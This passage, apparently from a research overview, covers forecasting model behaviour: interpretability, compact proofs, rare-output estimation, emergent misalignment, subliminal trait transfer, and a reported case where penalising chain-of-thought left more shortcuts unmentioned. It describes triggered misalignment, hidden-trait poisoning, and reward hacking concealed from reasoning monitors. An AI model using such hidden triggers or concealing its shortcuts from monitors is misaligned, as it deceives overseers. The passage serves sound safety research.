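This is some evidence that access to a model's activations helps to predict its behaviour, though the forecaster's input is only text. A copy of a model that reads the model's transcript computes the same activations as the original did, at least until further training changes the copy. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had no such access, but they also had no practice, whereas the forecaster had trained on many runs with known outcomes. A forecaster that started from random weights did worse, but it also started with no knowledge of language. Simpler internal measurements,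 such as the probability that the model gave to its answer, did worse than the forecaster too. Neither study therefore shows that predictions from activations are better than predictions from text when both predictors have had the same training.

The forecaster also needed new examples when the type of problem changed. After training on two datasets, it adapted to a third with up to 600 more training steps on runs whose outcomes were already known.

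### Predicting an unfamiliar kind of input

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The networks could learn either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a valid string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. The string "(())" passes both rules, while "))((" passes only the counting rule. Every string in the training data passed both rules or neither, so either rule would label all of them correctly.

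All the networks classified at least 99% of new strings of this familiar kind correctly. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings that passed only the counting rule. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Depth and weight decay, a training setting that pushes weights towards zero, both made a large difference. Chance also mattered, since changing only the random starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, could change the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

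The researchers then tried to predict each network's rule from its activations on familiar strings alone. Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position *j*. A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where

$$o(j) < c(j)$$

Some attention heads consistently gave such positions either more or less attention than the others. Li and colleagues call these hierarchical heads and expected networks that had them to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

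The training settings predicted a network's behaviour very well only when the researchers had already seen how other networks with the same settings behaved. On randomly chosen networks that the researchers had held back, a predictor that used only depth, width and weight decay had an AUROC of 0.95 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.85 for a predictor that used an internal feature, the presence of a hierarchical head. When the researchers instead held back every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for the training settings and 0.73 for the hierarchical head.

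A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turned English statements into questions. Given "The kettle that doesn't whistle does boil", a network that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't the kettle that whistle does boil?", while one that moves the main clause's auxiliary produces "Does the kettle that doesn't whistle boil?" Again, the training examples fitted both rules. An attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted the grammatical rule with an AUROC of 0.76. Of the networks with such a head, 76% followed that rule, but the published figures imply that about two-thirds of all the networks did, so the head was only modest evidence of which rule a network followed.

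Li and colleagues ablated the hierarchical heads' attention patterns by forcing the heads to attend equally to all earlier positions, which should have weakened the nesting rule if the heads carried it out. Networks whose heads always favoured the positions that broke the rule did follow it less closely afterwards. Networks whose heads favoured different positions depending on how the string ended followed the rule *more* closely, so these heads had interfered with the rule even though they were a reliable sign of it. In the question experiment, ablating the telltale heads changed almost nothing.

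Ablating a component lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on unfamiliar strings. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component can therefore seem unnecessary in every available test and still matter a great deal on other inputs.

A reading of a network's internals can support predictions even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the network works. Li and colleagues compare their method to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to painkiller tolerance without having to show that one causes the other. But establishing such a correlation requires a population. Li and colleagues had good reason to expect the link between heads and rules, but they could confirm it only by testing many similar networks on the unfamiliar strings. A company with one large model has no such population, and if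 it already had examples of the unfamiliar input, it could test the model on them directly.

### The part left unexplained

Eighteen of the bracket networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings, instead accepting those that began with an opening bracket and rejecting the rest. This shortcut would classify only about 75% of familiar strings correctly, but these networks got at least 99% right, so they must have classified those another way. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is a circuit left over from early in training, which the networks learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on others.

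Suppose a researcher had studied one of these networks on familiar strings and correctly concluded that it counted brackets. The researcher would have predicted that the network would accept every unfamiliar string, because each has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but it rejected about 55% of them.

A true but partial explanation predicts what a network will do with a new input only if the unexplained part stays quiet on that input. An invented case with two circuits shows why tests may give no warning. Suppose the warranty assistant tells a customer that he is covered whenever this score is positive:

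$$\text{score}(x) = A(x) + B(x)$$

Researchers understand circuit A, which checks the warranty terms and adds −4 to the score for a dropped kettle. Nobody has noticed circuit B, which adds 0.1 in every test conversation. The score is therefore −3.9, and the assistant correctly says that the warranty doesn't cover the kettle. In these tests, circuit A alone reproduces the score almost exactly, and ablating B makes no visible difference. But B adds 6 when a customer threatens to sue. The score is then 2, and the assistant wrongly tells the customer that the warranty covers the kettle.

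Studying circuit A further would not reveal this. The researchers need to know something about B, even if they never work out what B computes.

### Assuming the worst

If the researchers could prove that B never contributes more than 3, they could guarantee that the assistant would answer correctly about every dropped kettle. A proven limit of 6 would be too high to guarantee this.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this kind of reasoning to prove how accurate 151 small transformers were. Each transformer had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and had one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The researchers found that the head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in that number, and that the head copies what it attends to.

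A proof establishes a lower bound *b* on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[M(x) = \max(x)]\big] \ge b$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the network's answer to input *x*, and the indicator **1** is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. One can prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), which requires no understanding of how it works. Shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. Wherever the explanation does not determine the network's behaviour, the proof assumes the values that would harm accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

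| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation and simplify two of the paths further | 2 million | 28.3% |

The networks and their real accuracy are the same in every row. The guarantee weakens because the proof uses the worst-case value for everything the explanation leaves out, so more inputs count as possible failures. For instance, the explanation treats the attention a number receives as depending only on its size. This is nearly true, and proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy in those of the 151 networks where it was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way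 to grade mechanistic explanations from any source, where tight bounds suggest that an explanation is accurate and short proofs suggest that it is simple.

These proofs assume the worst case for the unexplained parts of the network, but they guarantee only average accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

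Worst-case errors also add up quickly. To shorten one proof, Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the most harmful way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. Suppose 100 unexplained components of the warranty assistant each raise or lower the score by 0.1. At worst, they all change it in the same direction and contribute 10, which would outweigh circuit A. If their signs are independent, they typically contribute about 0.1 × √100 = 1, and A still decides the answer. A large model has far more than 100 unexplained components, so proofs of this kind will probably guarantee very little about it. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens.

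### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, is developing such estimates. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of catastrophe. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure that directly, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately. Multiplying is valid only if the conditions are independent. If the same unusual input triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

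Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on small transformers. Given a precisely defined source *D* of random text, they wanted the probability that a particular token *t* would be the model's top choice:

$$p_t = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[M(x) = t\big]$$

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods for estimating how often a model outputs a given token, using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It measured the true values by running the models on 4.3 billion texts, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs. If a token never appears in that many runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 22,000, which is higher than any of the probabilities being estimated.

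One approach, importance sampling, searches for texts that lead to the token and then corrects for the search. If *D′* is the altered source of text that the search uses, then

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

A text that is 1,000 times more common under *D′* than under *D* counts as only a thousandth of a success.

Another approach uses activations from just before the output. It first rescales them to remove correlations, then splits each one into a part *a*, along a direction that favours the token, and a remainder *b*. It then combines parts from different texts:

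$$\hat p_t = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbf{1}\big[a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ produces } t\big]$$

About 65,000 runs therefore give 4.3 billion combinations, including many that no sampled text produced. The method treats the two parts as independent, though removing correlations does not guarantee that they are.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the loss *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate. On the four-layer model, the better method of searching for bad inputs scored 1.48, extrapolating from recombined activations scored 2.16, and a constant guess scored 2.62. Searching worked better than extrapolating, and both were better than guessing, but neither was precise. A method whose estimates were always nearly four times too low, or always 11 times too high, would also score 1.48.

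Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for this comparison Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, the search methods often found no suitable text for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. The recombination method never estimated zero, but it overestimated, most of all for the rarest tokens.

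Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let *s* be the token's score minus the score of its strongest rival, so that the model chooses the token when *s* reaches zero. With thresholds *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on that rise to zero, and *L*₀ = −∞,

$$p_t = \prod_k \Pr\big(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

The method could split an event with a probability of one in a billion into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it discards the activations that fall short and makes varied copies of the rest. Its estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but they varied more. But recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more than overestimates, as they might be for a catastrophic failure, because it tends to overestimate.

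The new method also makes an independence assumption, because the fitted distribution it uses to keep the varied copies realistic treats each coordinate of the activations separately. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to places where this distribution fitted badly, so unexplained structure in the activations again made the predictions less accurate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for estimating a network's average output without running the network. The methods start from the known distribution of the inputs and use the weights to approximate statistics of the activations, one layer at a time. These statistics, called cumulants, include averages, variances, correlations and more complicated relationships among several neurons. For a network of width *n* and a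 typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while the best method takes time proportional to *n*/ε² if ε is small enough. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The method's advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, using about as much computation as *N* samples. That many samples would be almost useless for estimating such small probabilities.

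However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. The method tracks simple statistics and drops more complicated ones, some of which may matter a great deal in a trained network. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record which ones matter during training, and has reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. An algorithm would use the resulting explanation to calculate the estimate, so the explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. The center's eventual plan, described in its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

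Even a perfect estimator of this kind would need an exact description of the inputs. Wu and Hilton could define their source of random text precisely, but a retailer cannot describe its customers' messages that precisely. If the description omits threats to sue, or makes them much rarer than they are in real conversations, the estimate will be too low, however well the algorithm accounts for circuit B.

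## Training effects that surprised researchers

Researchers can examine a trained network to help predict how it will treat a new input. Before training, they have only the starting model, the data and the scoring rule. Since 2025, several experiments have produced models that hardly anyone would have predicted from the data. Most were short fine-tuning runs, which should be the easiest kind to forecast because a capable starting model already exists. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) says the research community has "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise. Researchers later explained parts of the experimental results, which gives some idea of what a forecaster would have had to know.

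### Insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in the original study, 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a set of 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

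The most informative control used the same flawed code, but in response to users who wanted it for a computer security course. After training on this version, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The flaws alone therefore did not cause it, and it depended mostly on what the conversation implied about the reason for them. In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model was then broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have missed the misalignment.

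Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because they didn't have to predict what the training run would produce, but it makes it hard to argue that the outcome was obvious in advance.

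The effect turned out to be common. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, while good advice in the same areas did not. One model, trained only on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, so the data with the larger effect is also harder to catch by reading it.

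Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect. The scores used in reinforcement learning contain far less information than thousands of example answers, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took this as a sign that the training was strengthening something already in the model.

### Personas inside the model

According to the leading explanation, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and answers with many unacknowledged flaws fit a malicious or reckless character better than a competent assistant. On this account, fine-tuning on such answers strengthens that character in all contexts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the character by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and comparing each feature's average strength before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the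 model with each of the 1,000 features that had grown most. Ten controlled misalignment well, and the strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed misalignment.

This is good evidence about the cause, but the researchers found the feature by comparing a normal model with models that were already misaligned. Nobody would have known beforehand which of 2.1 million features to watch. Developers can now check this feature in later runs, and the researchers could sometimes use it to detect that a training procedure was producing misalignment before this showed in the model's sampled answers. The check is a useful early warning, but it requires a model already in training, so it can't forecast misalignment before the run.

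Nadaf instead started with the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any further training. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subject areas, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

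Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing these directions from its activations. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so removing the directions may just have stopped it from learning from that data. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

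These results suggest that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning, which a forecast would need. Nadaf went on to test something close to a forecast. For each question *q*, let *a*⁺ be a misaligned answer and *a*⁻ an aligned one of similar length. The model's leaning towards the misaligned answer is

$$\mathcal{M}(\theta) = \log p_\theta(a^+ \mid q) - \log p_\theta(a^- \mid q)$$

where θ stands for the weights. If *u* is the direction of the first update that a dataset would cause, then the slope of this leaning along *u*,

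$$R = \nabla \mathcal{M}(\theta_0) \cdot u$$

can be calculated at the starting weights θ₀ before any training takes place. Across questions, *R* had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the leaning actually moved, even after 375 updates.

This measurement was much less useful for predicting what the models would write. As expected, the first update on insecure code pushed towards misaligned answers slightly more strongly than the same code presented as teaching material. But after training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the teaching-material models 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original finding. Ordinary chat data, which was harmless, pushed towards misaligned answers more strongly than either, so a developer who used the measurement to screen training data would have rejected the chat data first.

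Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for deception, manipulation and similar traits in four open models. Steering with single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that they generated from the same content did. The effect apparently depends on whether the model reads about a villain or practises answering as one, which a forecaster could not tell from the list of features alone.

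The persona explanation may be incomplete. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on insecure code also damages the mechanisms a model uses to keep characters distinct and consistent. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds a regular relationship between the rate of unsafe behaviour on the subject of the training and the rate on other subjects. The first rate could therefore be used to estimate the second, though both are measured after fine-tuning. The relationship depends on which layers the training adjusts, and is often steeper for early layers.

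### A preference passed on through numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case in which, unlike with bad advice, nothing suspicious was visible in the training data. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that might refer to owls, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student developed a preference for owls. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and they also found it when they used computer code or chains of thought instead of numbers.

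The effect can be very large. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples that were produced in a similar way and meant to make the model favour Ronald Reagan. People and language models had filtered the examples to remove any apparent connection to him. The share of answers that named Reagan as the model's favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, although a keyword search and a check by GPT-4o had both predicted no bias. Training on data meant to make the model favour New York City instead reduced the share of answers naming it as the favourite place from 75.8% to 3.4%. Ordinary data lowered that share too, so some of these changes have nothing to do with a hidden preference.

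Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why such transfer is possible. Suppose that the teacher and the student start with the same weights θ₀, and that the teacher takes one small gradient step that reduces a loss *L*, which measures how far a model is from having the trait. The teacher's weights change by

$$\Delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$$

where ε is the small step size. Now give both models an unrelated prompt, such as a request for numbers. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

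$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta$$

To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's loss on the trait therefore changes by about

$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot \delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \le 0$$

So imitating the teacher on any set of prompts either moves the student towards the trait or leaves it unchanged. It is unchanged only if *J*Δ is zero, meaning that the teacher's new trait doesn't affect the outputs that the student copies.

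A toy model with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates this. It prints the number *u* + *v*, and *u* alone determines how strongly it prefers owls. The teacher's training raises *u* by 0.1, so its number rises by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match that number, which could have risen through a change in either weight. The student's gradient step raises both weights equally, because they contribute equally to the number. If each rises by 0.05, the student's number matches the teacher's, and the student gains half of the teacher's extra preference for owls. If the student were a different model that printed *v* − *u*, training it to raise its number by 0.1 would lower *u* by 0.05 and weaken its preference for owls.

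This is why nobody can discover the effect just by reading the data. The two students could train on the same numbers, and each student's weights would determine whether those numbers strengthen or weaken the preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, recount that the original researchers had a language model judge the data and also put the data in a model's prompt, but neither method revealed the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the effect, which would be surprising if the effect came from certain numbers being associated with owls.

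Hadley and Gultepe also tested this explanation more directly by adding random noise to a model's weights before making a teacher and a student from it. The transferred preference became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. If the transfer depended on faint but meaningful references to an animal in the numbers, the noise should have weakened it. The result suggests that accidental connections in the weights account for much of the effect, though it does not prove that they account for all of it.

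### From one step to a whole run

The theorem covers one small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps still move the student in the teacher's direction once the teacher is far from the shared starting point. It also does not determine how large the effect will be.

Researchers have tested longer training with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A teacher network is trained to recognise digits, while a student network is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs, which do not stand for any digit. The student still acquires some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces this to the layers shared by the digit outputs and the extra outputs. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step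 Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the student's updates stayed weakly aligned with learning to recognise digits throughout training, and that this alignment helped cause the result.

In language models, the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) can determine whether training has a noticeable effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, failed to transfer the preference because a few parameters had such large gradients that they dominated the updates. Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, did transfer it. Someone who knew the theorem, the data and the starting weights could still have made the wrong forecast by overlooking the optimiser.

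Blank and colleagues also found a simple internal explanation. Telling the teacher that it loves an animal shifts its activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns to add a similar direction to its own activations. To predict which of 16 animal preferences would pass to a student, they steered the untrained model with each teacher's direction. This predicted the strength of the transferred preference fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The four preferences that steering could not produce did not transfer. Steering did produce a preference for peacocks, which did not transfer after two passes through the data but did after ten.

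The researchers did forecast this from a model's internals, but they knew what the teacher had been told. A company that receives only the numbers cannot calculate the teacher's direction this way. Developers often train models on other models' outputs, as DeepSeek did when it combined its specialist models into one. If a specialist and the final model share a starting point, an unnoticed habit in the specialist could pass to the final model through examples unrelated to that habit.

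### Old names and ordinary virtues

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published further experiments in which small, harmless-looking datasets had odd effects. They fine-tuned one model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were in the 19th century, describing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They trained another on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and did not identify Hitler by itself, but the model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned.

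*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a related case and reproduces it on Qwen3-14B. The training data only matched numbers with places. In one example, the answer to a request for a place related to the number 91 was "Danzig", the German name for what is now Gdańsk, Poland. The data contained no nationalist text, yet the trained model brought up German nationalism and the Nazi era unprompted.

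Each result has a simple explanation in hindsight. A writer who uses 19th-century bird names probably lives in the 19th century, and one who writes "Danzig" may be a German of an earlier period. But a historian or a collector of old books could also use those bird names, and neither would think of the telegraph as new. The data fits all of these writers, so a forecaster would have to know which one the model would imitate.

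Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the reformed killer robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that it was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the robot's original murderous goals. Every training example was benevolent, so to predict this, a forecaster would have needed to consider what else the model had learned about the character.

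These datasets were designed to produce striking results. Hunter and colleagues looked for side effects more systematically by training three models towards each of 24 traits and measuring all the others. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of cooperative behaviour increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Examples of duty-based ethics increased self-preservation by 0.57, and examples of virtue ethics increased spitefulness by 0.56. They ran each combination only once, but these effects were in the same direction in all three models. Most side effects were smaller, typically about a quarter of the size of the intended change.

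Everyday fine-tuning can also have side effects. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on ordinary instructions with no safety-related content, and its rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.8% to 44.9%. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that fine-tunes a customer-support model on normal conversations and wonders whether it still refuses harmful requests as reliably. They note that developers can observe such changes only by testing the finished model.

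### A penalty on the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a training error in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its chain of thought. To estimate the effect of such an error, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model, and published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in a forum thread, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

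If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who measured success by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in mentions.

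Researchers had expected this kind of result. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already produced a similar one by penalising a model for writing about cheating. Researchers were surprised that the penalty had reached the reasoning at all in this case. Anyone who knew that it had could have predicted the direction of the change, though probably not its size.

### Three causes

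These surprises have three main causes, which can occur together. Anyone forecasting a training run needs different information to account for each cause.

An effect may depend on the starting model. This is clearest in subliminal learning, where training on the same numbers can transmit a preference to one model and do nothing to another. This dependence may also help explain why insecure code made GPT-4o so much worse than teaching material did, while Nadaf found no such difference in a smaller model's answers. In these cases, forecasters need access to the starting weights, or at least experience with similar models. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of fine-tuning in other models predicted those of the same fine-tuning in the model of interest, with a correlation of 0.71.

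A training effect may depend on what the data implies rather than on its literal content. Insecure code implies something about the person who wrote it, and the name "Danzig" suggests when and where the speaker lives. Forecasters can read the data, but they have to guess which implication the model will learn and how widely the model will apply it. Language models are not yet good at forecasting these effects either. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict side effects from a description of the training, its forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.35.

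An effect may also depend on what the reward actually measures. Google's penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but it also reduced mentions of them. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, which probably favoured agreeable replies, may similarly have contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy. Forecasters need to know how the scoring works in practice, including its bugs, and which behaviours it makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring these pressures on behaviour during reinforcement learning.

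A scoring error is probably the easiest of these causes to catch before a run, because developers can inspect the scoring code and try it on sample responses. The implications of the training data are harder to anticipate because there are so many, but a careful reader might at least list the likely ones. Reading the owl numbers doesn't help, so a forecaster would have to run the starting model on them and examine the resulting activations or gradients.

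## Forecasting from data before training

Developers have to decide whether a large training run is worth its cost, so they already make some forecasts before it starts. How well these work depends on what they try to predict. Suppose the retailer plans to fine-tune its assistant on a year of its own chat logs. It might want to know any of five things in advance, listed here from easiest to hardest:

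1. *Loss*: how well the model will predict a given kind of text, averaged over many tokens.
2. *A benchmark score*: what share of a fixed set of questions it will answer correctly.
3. *The average shift in a named trait*: for example, how much more often it will flatter customers across a set of test conversations.
4. *The reply to a given prompt*: what it will tell the customer with the dropped kettle, or how likely each possible answer is.
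5. *The absence of any serious failure*: that no message a customer might send will lead to a seriously harmful reply, except perhaps at some tiny rate.

Someone who could predict a model's reply to every prompt could calculate its scores and trait averages, but different sets of replies can have the same average. For example, if flattery becomes 50 percentage points more common in 1% of conversations and about half a point less common in the rest, its average rate stays the same.

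### Loss

If a model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Developers forecast the average loss with scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of smaller training runs. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the curve

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

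where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Doubling the number of tokens would lower this by only 0.03.

Such forecasts can be very accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. This did not require understanding the internals of any of these models.

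A scaling law holds only for a particular recipe, meaning the architecture, the data and the training method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. For small models trained with a fixed amount of compute, they found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. A scaling law fitted to a 2019 recipe would therefore give badly wrong predictions for a 2025 one.

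Recent data from OpenAI show how much a change of trend can matter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, as a common measure of progress for AI developers. OpenAI also published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on internal code kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

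A standard scaling law would suggest a slowdown. Suppose that loss depends on compute *C* as *L* = *E* + *kC*⁻ᵇ, and that the logarithm of compute grows by *g* each year. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -bg\,(L - E)$$

so the yearly improvement shrinks as the loss approaches its floor *E*. For the loss to fall seven times faster, compute must have grown much faster than before, or the recipe must have improved.

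Both may have happened. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum thread, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and used the research and compute that had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation. Anyone who extended the old trend in January 2026 would have been wrong in either case. OpenAI may still have forecast each new model's loss accurately, because it could make small test runs with the new recipe.

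Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would leave most of what people care about in a model unknown. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss is even less informative about flattery, because a model can become much more flattering and still predict ordinary text almost equally well.

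### Benchmark scores

OpenAI also used smaller models to predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

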